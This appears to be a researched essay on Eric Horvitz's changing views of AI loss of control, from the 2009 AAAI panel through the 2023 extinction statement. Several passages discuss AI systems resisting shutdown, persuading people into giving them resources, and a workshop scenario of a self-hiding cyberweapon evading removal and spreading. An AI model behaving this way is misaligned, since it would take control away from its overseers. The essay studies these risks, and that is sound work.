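# Eric Horvitz on long-term AI risk and loss of control

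## The 2008–2009 AAAI panel and its doubts about an intelligence explosion

Eric Horvitz is an American computer scientist and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Most of his research concerns how a person or machine should make decisions under uncertainty, with limited time and computing power. The biography accompanying *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, his address as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), lists "bounded optimality" among his subjects, meaning the best that a reasoner with limited resources can do. He has directed Microsoft's research laboratories and, according to ACM's *AI, People, and the Open World with Eric Horvitz*, won the Feigenbaum Prize and the Allen Newell Award for his work on AI.

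Horvitz has taken part in the debate over the long-term risks of AI since 2008. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and people often describe this as a change from dismissing the danger to warning of it. The claim that he once dismissed it is based on a panel he convened as AAAI's president, and mostly on a few lines of the panel's report.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote about such a system in 1965, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine"; the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) includes the passage. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at all such activities could design a better machine than humans can. That machine could design a better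 one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the argument needs a threshold, because each improvement helps the system find the next only beyond some level of ability. Later writers, notably the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, spoke of a "singularity".

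Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, direct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. An intelligence explosion could cause this, but a system could also escape correction without being superintelligent. The panel assessed the two prospects separately.

### Why Horvitz convened the panel

Horvitz explained his reasons to John Markoff of The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (July 2009). "Something new has taken place in the past five to eight years," he said. He thought technologists were replacing religion, and that their ideas had something in common with the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of days. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was promising longer lives and great wealth from ultra-smart machines, while Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the prospect of such machines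 unnerving. As both camps grew louder, Horvitz felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make "some sort of statement or assessment."

That description makes the panel sound like a response to outsiders. Grosz and Stone (2018), who both sat on the panel, called it a "largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI" in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. The two descriptions are compatible if AI researchers were meant to settle their views among themselves and then share them with the public. Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who had organised a famous meeting of biologists in 1975, gave The New York Times a reason not to delay talking to the public. He said that with genetically modified food, the sides had become entrenched before scientists engaged the public, and after that people talked past each other.

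The theme of Horvitz's presidency was AI in the "open world", outside the laboratory. In his slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) presented the technical challenges of such systems alongside their influence on society, immediately before discussing the panel.

Under the charge that AAAI published, panel members were to review and respond to concerns about losing control of "computer-based intelligences", separate the myths from the "potential realities", and consider whether AI research needed guidelines. The charge also cited Good and Vinge.

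### Members and timetable

Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the 25-member panel. The other members were Alan Mackworth, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Craig Boutilier, David McAllester, David Parkes, David Waltz, Diana Spears, Edwina Rissland, Greg Cooper, Manuela Veloso, Margaret Boden, Michael Wellman, Milind Tambe, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone, Sarit Kraus, Sebastian Thrun, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Toru Ishida.

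The panelists were prominent AI researchers, but Wallach and Allen (2009) complained almost immediately, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that nobody from their own field, machine ethics, had been at the meeting. The panel seems to have partly agreed, since one of its recommendations was to bring in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

McAllester chaired a subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", Tambe one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and Waltz one on ethical and legal challenges. The members began in mid-2008 with phone calls and email, then met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast (The New York Times gave the date as 25 February). AAAI's group photograph shows 19 of them. On 15 July they gave a one-hour briefing in Pasadena at IJCAI, the main international AI conference. IJCAI's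 programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six other members as speakers, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester.

The chairs' interim report followed in August.

### What the panel concluded

According to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the subgroup on pace, concerns and control read earlier work on the intelligence explosion and on behavioural rules for autonomous systems similar to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Its members thought that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. The chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

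Despite these doubts, panellists had a "shared sense" that studying ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computational systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. The chairs wrote that such technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely each variant was and what risks it carried.

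The subgroup suggested public outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" that would explain why scientists felt comfortable. It also suggested more education about the promise of AI and returning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

The last two pieces of advice are in tension. If an intelligence explosion still lacked a good definition and its likelihood still needed research, it is hard to see what justified the panel in reassuring the public that one was unlikely. The two do not strictly contradict each other, since it is sensible to fund research into risks considered small. But the panellists had judged the likelihood low before the analysis some of them were asking for.

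Reporting on the Pasadena briefing for New Scientist, Campbell (2009) wrote in *Smart machines* that the panellists unanimously agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines would start in the foreseeable future, though they accepted that it was theoretically possible. Dietterich said, "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries."

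The word "overall" was accurate, because at least one member, McAllester, did not share the scepticism of the control subgroup he had chaired. He discussed his views that same month with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who recorded them in *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009). McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected two milestones: computers that people can easily converse with, and later a computer that "boot straps itself to a better self" and then does so again. Fortnow disagreed because he believed human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. The interim report does not indicate that McAllester's view differed from his subgroup's.

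Horvitz's own summary changed over time. His 2016 slides list the panel's longer-term findings as "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", a need to study the specification, robustness and control of AI behaviour, and "Research guidelines, relevance of containment". They describe a difference of opinion rather than overall scepticism. What McAllester told Fortnow suggests that the panel did disagree, but the slides omit that most members were sceptical. The interim report doesn't mention containment, though the subject did come up in 2009. The New York Times reported, alongside Horvitz's remarks about avoiding a technological catastrophe, that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory.

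The panel showed the most concern about the nearer-term risks that worried the other two subgroups. Criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about a person over a long period and then acted in secret. The chairs knew of no such case but wanted research on defences before one occurred. Campbell gave the example of a smartphone virus that reads the phone owner's messages and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little help from the thieves. Mitchell said, "If we could do it, they could." The panel also discussed privacy, liability for costly mistakes by autonomous systems, machines that display feelings they do not have, and ways for machines to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties to the people working with them.

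In the New Scientist article, Horvitz added his own warning that, apart from malware, we were close to creating systems so complex and opaque that we would not understand them. He therefore took some dangers from the systems themselves seriously in 2009. His doubts, as far as the panel's report expresses them, were about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control.

### The comparison with 1975

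Journalists emphasized that the panel had met at Asilomar. In 1975, Berg and more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers had met there to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already halted certain experiments, and the meeting produced guidelines under which the work could continue. The New York Times wrote that the AI researchers "purposefully evoked" the 1975 meeting.

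Horvitz and Selman accepted the comparison with the biologists' 1975 Asilomar meeting up to a point. They shared its aim of social responsibility among scientists and wanted a report as crisp and readable as the 1975 one. But they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". The biologists had met during a moratorium, when a new and fast-moving ability to alter genes needed urgent attention. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists said the sense of urgency was among non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film then in preparation.

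### The reasons the report left out

The subgroup wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but the report does not include it. The report shows that the experts had considered the argument for an intelligence explosion and found it unconvincing. It does not show which step they rejected, which matters because different objections would justify different amounts of worry. The experts may have thought that machines would never be good at designing machines, that each improvement would be harder to find than the last, or simply that all this was a very long way off.

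Some reasons for the panel's doubts can be pieced together from other sources. Campbell reported that the sceptics pointed to the lack of any project that could lead to a self-improving system. Dietterich observed that much AI research went into "idiot-savants" that were good at one narrow thing, rather than into general intelligence. The chairs cited the field's disappointing pace to explain why 2009 was unlike 1975. These are all reasons to think that an explosion was not close, but they don't bear on what would happen once somebody did build a self-improving machine, or on whether people could control it. Some of the panel's own estimates for human-level AI were as short as 20 years, so the report needed to put a time limit on "low likelihood", but it did not.

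The panel's judgement should surely carry some weight even without an explanation. The panellists knew AI as well as anyone, had spent months on the question, and had read the writings they doubted. People did treat the report as an authority. According to notes on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the economist Robin Hanson cited it against alarmism when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the idea that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. But expertise in building the narrow systems of 2009 did not obviously qualify the panellists to forecast a process that nobody had seen. A joint summary also leaves out who disagreed and how strongly, as McAllester's case shows.

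The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* included the report as a chapter, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), along with two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, read the report as a product of disappointment and frustration. He argued that AI had gone so long without a breakthrough that its leading scientists had confined themselves to a narrow idea of what AI was. Arel wanted them to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask what followed, for instance how long people would have before they could no longer steer it. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a singularity, was much friendlier. He picked out the points he agreed with but did not address the panel's scepticism. He most strongly endorsed the point about better collaboration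 between people and machines, which he thought was the most important way to secure a good outcome.

Neither chair seems to have answered Arel or published the missing rationale. The natural place for it was the panel's final report, which The New York Times had expected before the end of 2009, but the panel appears never to have produced one. The abstract of the 2012 chapter still has the sentence from August 2009 saying that the panel had yet to issue a final report. In 2018 Grosz and Stone referred readers to AAAI's web page for the findings, and in 2026 that page has the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena but no final report. The panel did lead to a successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study back to the panel.

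### Selman's account, five years on

Selman discussed the panel in a talk about five years later, and his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, give the frankest description of the mood in 2009. The general feeling was that developments in AI required careful study, with "no high urgency for immediate action". The panellists found the warnings about risk, which had come from outside the field, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

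By the time of the talk, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual input, but nothing did. Selman said that even Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005, had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, the older methods had input they could use. The advance came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Arel had named deep learning in his 2012 reply as an example of what neuroscience could inspire. Selman conceded that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers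 had given up on neural networks. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to the field.

This weakened the panel's best-documented reason for scepticism, the slow pace of progress. It did not show that an intelligence explosion was likely, and Selman did not claim that it did. He still listed common sense and the deeper meaning of language as unsolved. He used an example from Etzioni in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a machine has to work out that "it" refers to the table.

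Selman said that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. He also gave a new reason why the 1975 meeting was a poor guide. The biologists' experiments had posed immediate risks, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments had done much to reduce them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that self-driving cars and trading systems need. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either separate AI modules that monitor a running system or provable limits on its behaviour. The second approach was a version of the verification research that the panel had asked for in 2009.

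## Doubts about runaway AI and support for studying it, 2014–2017

In early 2014 Horvitz asked colleagues at Stanford to take on the kind of work the AAAI panel had begun and continue it for a hundred years. Stanford agreed that June. Under the plan for AI100, a standing committee would recruit a new study panel every five years to assess AI's progress and its effects on people. Horvitz wrote a memo to frame the project and suggested 18 topics, including privacy, warfare, the economy, the philosophy of mind and "Loss of control of AI systems".

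Under that heading Horvitz noted that people had imagined a dangerous superintelligence arising either through a slow and "insidious course of refinement" or through a much faster evolution toward a singularity. He asked, without answering, whether such outcomes were possible, what paths might lead to them, what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and what research would help. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. Studies could do this by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to prevent them.

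Horvitz also wanted technical work that would matter only if the danger was real, though a suspicious reader could take the memo as a plan for calming the public. For instance, he asked how to specify and verify safe behaviour in autonomous systems, and whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and ask a person for help. He also asked whether anxiety about losing control might slow or shut down important AI research, and he expected delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced.

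*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the 2016 report of AI100's first study panel, states that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, objected to the line in his book *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) reproduces. He was surprised that AI researchers themselves were now calling such AI impossible. Horvitz had not called it impossible in the memo.

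### The award video and the open letter

Horvitz talked about the future of AI in a video marking his Feigenbaum Prize, which AAAI awarded him in January 2015. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quoted him on the long-term worry that people might lose control of some kinds of intelligence: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to keep control because developers would be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". He also expected AI to bring incredible benefits in science, education and daily life.

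Horvitz's confidence rested on his prediction that the makers of AI would take enough care to keep it under control. He did not argue that a machine could never escape control. He also told the BBC that AI would be "the next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" among the big technology companies. That gives some reason to doubt his prediction, because competition gives companies an incentive to release systems early. He did not explain how they would stay careful under that pressure.

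The BBC also reported that Horvitz thought AI systems could achieve consciousness. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* made the stronger claim that he believed machine intelligence "will reach a human-level consciousness". Neither outlet quoted him on this, so it is hard to tell how confident he was. In any case, a machine would not need to be conscious to resist correction.

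Journalists presented Horvitz as the opponent of famous pessimists. The BBC contrasted him with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that such machines could "spell the end of the human race", and with Elon Musk, who had compared building AI to "summoning the demon". HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* set him against Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates. Horvitz was more guarded in the blog post that accompanied the video, writing that he was optimistic but that people needed to "remain vigilant" about risks. He named threats to privacy and the use of AI in high-stakes settings such as cars and surgical robots, where systems had to behave safely in unforeseen situations.

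Earlier that month Horvitz, Hawking and Musk had all signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which more than 8,000 people signed, called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described this research in a companion document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They thanked Horvitz for his feedback and quoted both the AAAI panel's report and AI100's questions about loss of control.

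Russell and colleagues wrote their case for safety research so that doubters could accept it. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They argued that a modest investment was justified if the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks was more than negligible. They added that confident dismissals had often been wrong. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

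The document also treated loss of control as a serious technical problem. A system choosing the best way to complete a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, including being switched off or given a different task. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist such interventions, and on ways to contain systems that might otherwise behave badly. Horvitz's signature is good evidence that he supported this research, but little evidence of how he rated the risk, because he could endorse the work without thinking the danger likely.

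### The January article and the quarrel over it

On 26 January 2015 the Computing Community Consortium's blog published the opening of *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), an article by Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, who had been a member of the 2008–2009 panel and was now AAAI's president. They discussed programming errors, cyberattacks and AI systems that take instructions too literally, and wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

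A user of LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated the dangers of superintelligence, posted an extract that originally ended with that sentence. A commenter called jsteinhardt, who knew of Dietterich and Horvitz, found it hard to believe that they held the view it suggested, and objected that the extract stopped halfway through a paragraph. In the next sentence, the two men had conceded that "a great deal of work" remained on the risks of relying on AI. The user added the missing passages and eventually renamed the post *(misleading title removed)*, but still maintained that the quotation was accurate and that the article played down superintelligence.

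The user had two more substantial complaints. The first was that Dietterich and Horvitz had called misunderstood instructions "not a new problem", yet their remedy was a system that knew what people would consider reasonable and noticed when it had misunderstood, and AI in 2015 could do neither. The second was that they had not addressed the idea that superintelligence would make control a different and harder kind of problem. The user suspected that they did not believe superintelligence would ever arrive.

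Another commenter replied that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third names on the Future of Life Institute's letter. The commenter took them to be telling the public not to panic because researchers recognised the importance of safety and were working on it. The user answered that the field did not have the problem under control and that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence.

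The criticism that the two men were dismissive applies more to their January article than to them. They did write the science-fiction line, and they closed by calling for research on the three risks they had listed, which included superintelligence only as an extreme case of misunderstood instructions. But they had just signed a letter supporting much broader research. When they revised the article for publication that autumn, they removed the science-fiction line and explicitly called for work on superintelligence.

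### The October article

The revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), appeared in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Dietterich and Horvitz started with the intelligence explosion, and admitted that nobody had explored the possibility in depth with formal methods. Still, they thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. But they added that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

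They also warned that an autonomous system "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to do great harm if someone connected it to dangerous resources without careful human oversight and mechanisms for failing safely. Their examples were large weapons systems, major parts of the financial markets, devices that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, and task markets, in which a system can hire people and machines to do work for it.

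They concluded that computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They ended the article by calling for deeper study of how superintelligence or anything else might lead to "even temporary losses of control". If researchers found a significant risk, they would have to develop safety practices to remove or reduce it.

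Dietterich and Horvitz considered five nearer risks more pressing:

- **Bugs.** Programming errors in AI software could be costly or fatal, and engineers found it difficult to guarantee the behaviour of systems built by machine learning.
- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker could change how a system behaved by tampering with its training data or with the preferences programmed into it.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice.** A system might carry out an instruction literally and miss what the person meant.
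- **Shared autonomy.** People who suddenly take over from a machine may not understand the situation, as when pilots take over from an autopilot.
- **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation might already be partly responsible for the gap between economic output per person and typical wages.

The third is named after the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In the article's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as quickly as possible", and the car, taking this literally, might drive at 125 mph and endanger everyone nearby. Dietterich and Horvitz saw many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence as versions of this mistake. They wanted systems that could work out what people intended, judge whether most people would find a request reasonable, stop to "ask for directions" and always remain open to feedback.

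This is sensible advice for a car, but the last requirement is the hardest to meet in a much more capable system, which may understand that its user wants it to stop and still have a reason to continue. Russell and colleagues had this problem in mind when they asked for corrigible systems. Dietterich and Horvitz did not show how to make a powerful system behave as they said a safe one should.

### How complexity might prevent an explosion

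Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Simple arithmetic shows why Dietterich and Horvitz thought it mattered, though they gave no calculation themselves.

Suppose a planner must make n yes-or-no choices and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so 50 choices require about a million billion checks. Suppose a computer can just finish those in the time available. Each extra choice doubles the work, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about 60 choices. A computer a million times faster could handle about 70. If the work grew as n² instead, the 1,000-fold speed-up would let the computer handle problems about 32 times as large.

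Suppose that designing a better AI system is a problem of this exponential kind. An AI designs a successor 1,000 times faster than itself, but the next design problem involves 10 more choices and so needs about 1,000 times as much work. The next generation therefore takes as long to arrive as the last, and progress stays steady instead of accelerating into an explosion.

Dietterich developed the argument in an essay of his own the same year. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), he wrote that virtually all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, a technical category for which, on the understanding of the time, the cost of a solution grows exponentially with the problem's size. Programmers get round this by finding some special structure in a problem that allows a short cut. An intelligence explosion would therefore need a system to keep discovering such structures,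 and Dietterich divided the process into four steps:

1. The system performs experiments on the world, to learn things people do not already know.
2. It discovers new simplifying structures that make hard problems manageable.
3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that exploit them.
4. It gives these "offspring" autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the whole process.

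The complexity argument applies to the second step. Dietterich hoped the short cuts might run out but did not count on it, since few computer scientists would claim that their research had reached its limits. He concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". Only the fourth step seemed dangerous to him, and he proposed to prevent an explosion there by limiting the resources that an automated designer could pass on to its creations. He thought this was easy in practice because engineers do it whenever they test a new device. He considered a system that talked people into giving it more resources good material for science fiction. Anyone who finds such persuasion plausible will have much less confidence in his safeguard.

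Other computer scientists also used the complexity argument. Michael Littman of Brown University raised it against "runaway intelligence" in the same week as the January article, according to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015). In April 2026, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, still cited computational complexity against fears of superintelligence in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026).

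### What complexity does not rule out

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the most detailed reply in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Branwen was answering the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, who had drawn broader conclusions than Horvitz did, but several of the points also apply to Horvitz's article.

The first is that the standard results concern perfect solutions to the hardest cases. A system may do very well on typical cases, or settle for an almost perfect solution. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Naam's own example was computational chemistry, including protein folding, and Branwen pointed to AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that later learned to predict protein structures.

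Complexity also limits human brains. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution, not efficient solutions to every hard problem. Even a modest advantage can be decisive if repeated. Based on chess ratings from around 2016, the best program would beat Magnus Carlsen in about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

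Finally, an intelligence explosion does not have to continue forever to be dangerous. Branwen compares it to a runaway train, which escapes its operators' control without ever approaching the speed of light. The steady improvement in the arithmetic above could still take machines far beyond human ability if it did not stop first.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had anticipated part of this reply in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He accepted that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that AI relies on rules of thumb, but argued that rules of thumb have fundamental limits too. He was right that some problems would be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence that accepted approximate answers, but this matters for human safety only if a machine would have to solve those problems to get out of control.

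Horvitz had studied reasoning with limited resources, so he knew better than most people that a reasoner can do well without perfect answers. Russell and colleagues cited his 1987 paper on the subject in their research agenda. The complexity argument is a fair reason to doubt that improvement would accelerate without limit, but it is much weaker support for calling the risk of losing control "very small", as Horvitz's own concession about "significant jumps" shows. The "far in the future" claim rested more on the article's remark that researchers had made "surprisingly little progress" on general intelligence. The AAAI panel had based its scepticism on the same slow pace six years earlier.

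### The Arizona workshop

By early 2017 Horvitz was helping to organise the research he had called for. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* lists him among the scientific organisers of the institute's conference that year. On 24–26 February he held a workshop at Arizona State University with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Lawrence Krauss. *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, records that people from several organisations in that field took part, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

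Musk and Tallinn funded the project. Krauss told Bloomberg, in a report that TechCentral republished, that some of its more pessimistic backers had thought Horvitz was too positive when planning began about two years earlier, around the time of the award video. Horvitz answered that AI could progress and win public confidence only if people aired every concern in full.

About 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists attended. The organisers had asked them to submit realistic worst-case scenarios set five to 25 years ahead. The people who wrote the winning entries led the sessions. In each session, a red team of about four people explained how the attack would work, and a blue team of similar size tried to stop it.

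Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University and John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's research agency, led a session on a cyberweapon that hides itself, evades every attempt to remove it and spreads from its intended target to the wider internet. It would resemble Stuxnet, the virus built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, but be stealthier and more autonomous. The blue team argued that such advanced AI would need so much computing power and communication that defenders would notice it. The red team replied that attackers could hide the activity behind something innocent, such as an addictive video game that they persuaded people to play. When asked, Launchbury said the defenders had not done well.

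The scenario starts as misuse, with people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and becomes loss of control once the weapon spreads beyond its target. It does not require a superintelligence. It is close to the danger Dietterich and Horvitz described in 2015, of an autonomous system that does great damage without being especially clever.

In another session Michael Wellman, who had served on the AAAI panel, presented an AI that manipulated the stock market. The defenders suggested treating such attacks like malware and recognising them from a database of known methods, which Wellman thought could be useful in finance. CSER left with plans to explore the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity, and with ideas for new regulation of automated finance and healthcare.

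## The 2023 extinction statement and what his signature meant

In autumn 2022 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a team at its partner Microsoft early access to GPT-4, a new large language model. Such models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Horvitz chaired Aether, Microsoft's AI ethics committee, whose members were to check the model for problems with safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness.

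Horvitz wrote in *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (Horvitz, 2023) that GPT-4 left him "awestruck". Tens of millions of people were then using an earlier model in ChatGPT, and the improvement over it felt to him like a "phase transition", the physics term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. He thought GPT-4's successors would probably make further jumps.

In late March 2023 Horvitz and his co-authors published their observations of GPT-4 in a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks. He summarised the findings for Fortune magazine in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts* (Mathews, 2023). The team had not expected a system with no training on visual information to draw or recognise images,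 but GPT-4 did both after short, simple requests. He gave another example in *Flourishing in the age of AI*, a January 2025 interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI. The team had asked GPT-4 how to handle a Thanksgiving dinner where someone's mother and uncle were arguing about vaccination. It advised making sure both knew how deeply the speaker loved them, and he thought it did "a beautiful job".

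The paper also covered GPT-4's limits. The model was poor at backtracking, or abandoning an earlier step that turns out to be wrong. It could prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, yet it made mistakes in multiplication. Horvitz called it "fabulously brilliant and embarrassingly stupid" and concluded that its intelligence was not really like a person's. He was uncertain whether language models would lead to general intelligence, and said that striking a few sparks from flint does not mean you can make something that lasts.

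Still, GPT-4 weakened one of his old reasons for doubt. In 2015 he and Dietterich had judged the risk of losing control to be worth studying but very small, partly because researchers had made so little progress on general intelligence. He now said they had made a good deal of progress.

### The Fortune interview

Mathews's interview with Horvitz appeared on 30 April 2023, when people in the industry were arguing about whether to slow down. In March the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. The signers warned of "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds. By late April more than 20,000 people had signed it, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few Microsoft engineers.

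Horvitz told Mathews that he respected the signers and found their concern reasonable, but would prefer "more knowledge, and even an acceleration of research and development". He called the request for a six-month pause ill-defined, doubted that a pause was feasible and thought six months too short to mean much. He said anyone proposing a pause should specify what to stop and why, and compare the drawbacks with those of investigating more deeply. He wanted people to "jump in, as opposed to pause", and invest in understanding, guiding and regulating the technology.

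These are reasonable objections to the letter, but Horvitz overstated the conflict between pausing and studying. The signers wanted to halt the development of the largest models, and researchers could have kept studying GPT-4 in the meantime. Faster research and development might also produce stronger models before anyone understood the current ones. Horvitz did not say how he would speed up research into understanding models without also speeding up the development of stronger ones.

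Mathews had also asked whether large language models could be "existentially dangerous". Horvitz didn't answer directly, but when she next asked what concerned him most and least, he said he was "least concerned with science-fiction-centric notions" of AI taking over, in which people are "outsmarted by these machines in a way that we can't escape". He was perhaps most concerned about bad actors using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation, which he said was already happening. He feared this could erode democracy, which depends on informed citizens. Since 2019 he had helped lead work on media provenance, a way of certifying that nobody has altered a picture or video between the camera and the viewer's screen.

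The reference to science fiction recalls the line that he and Dietterich had dropped from their 2015 article. Yet Horvitz admitted in the same interview that "we don't understand everything about what's happening in these models," adding, "No one does yet." That ignorance ought to worry anyone relying on people to stay in control. He sympathised with the signers' anxiety about it, and wanted more intensive study and systems that could better explain what they were doing.

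He also described how Microsoft tested its new Bing chatbot. Staff tried to make it misbehave, and then the company released it to a limited number of users. Some of them kept conversations going for hours and pushed the system in ways that Microsoft's testers had not. Horvitz presented this as a success for careful release. But the developers had also failed to foresee how their system would behave, and in 2015 he had based his confidence about control on developers' care.

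### The statement and its signers

A month after the interview, on 30 May, Horvitz signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The sentence gives no probability or date, and does not specify how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, deliberately kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies. He thought a menu of 30 possible interventions would dilute the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

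More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed. KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* contrasted the support of Microsoft's technology and science officers with the company's earlier refusal to back a pause.

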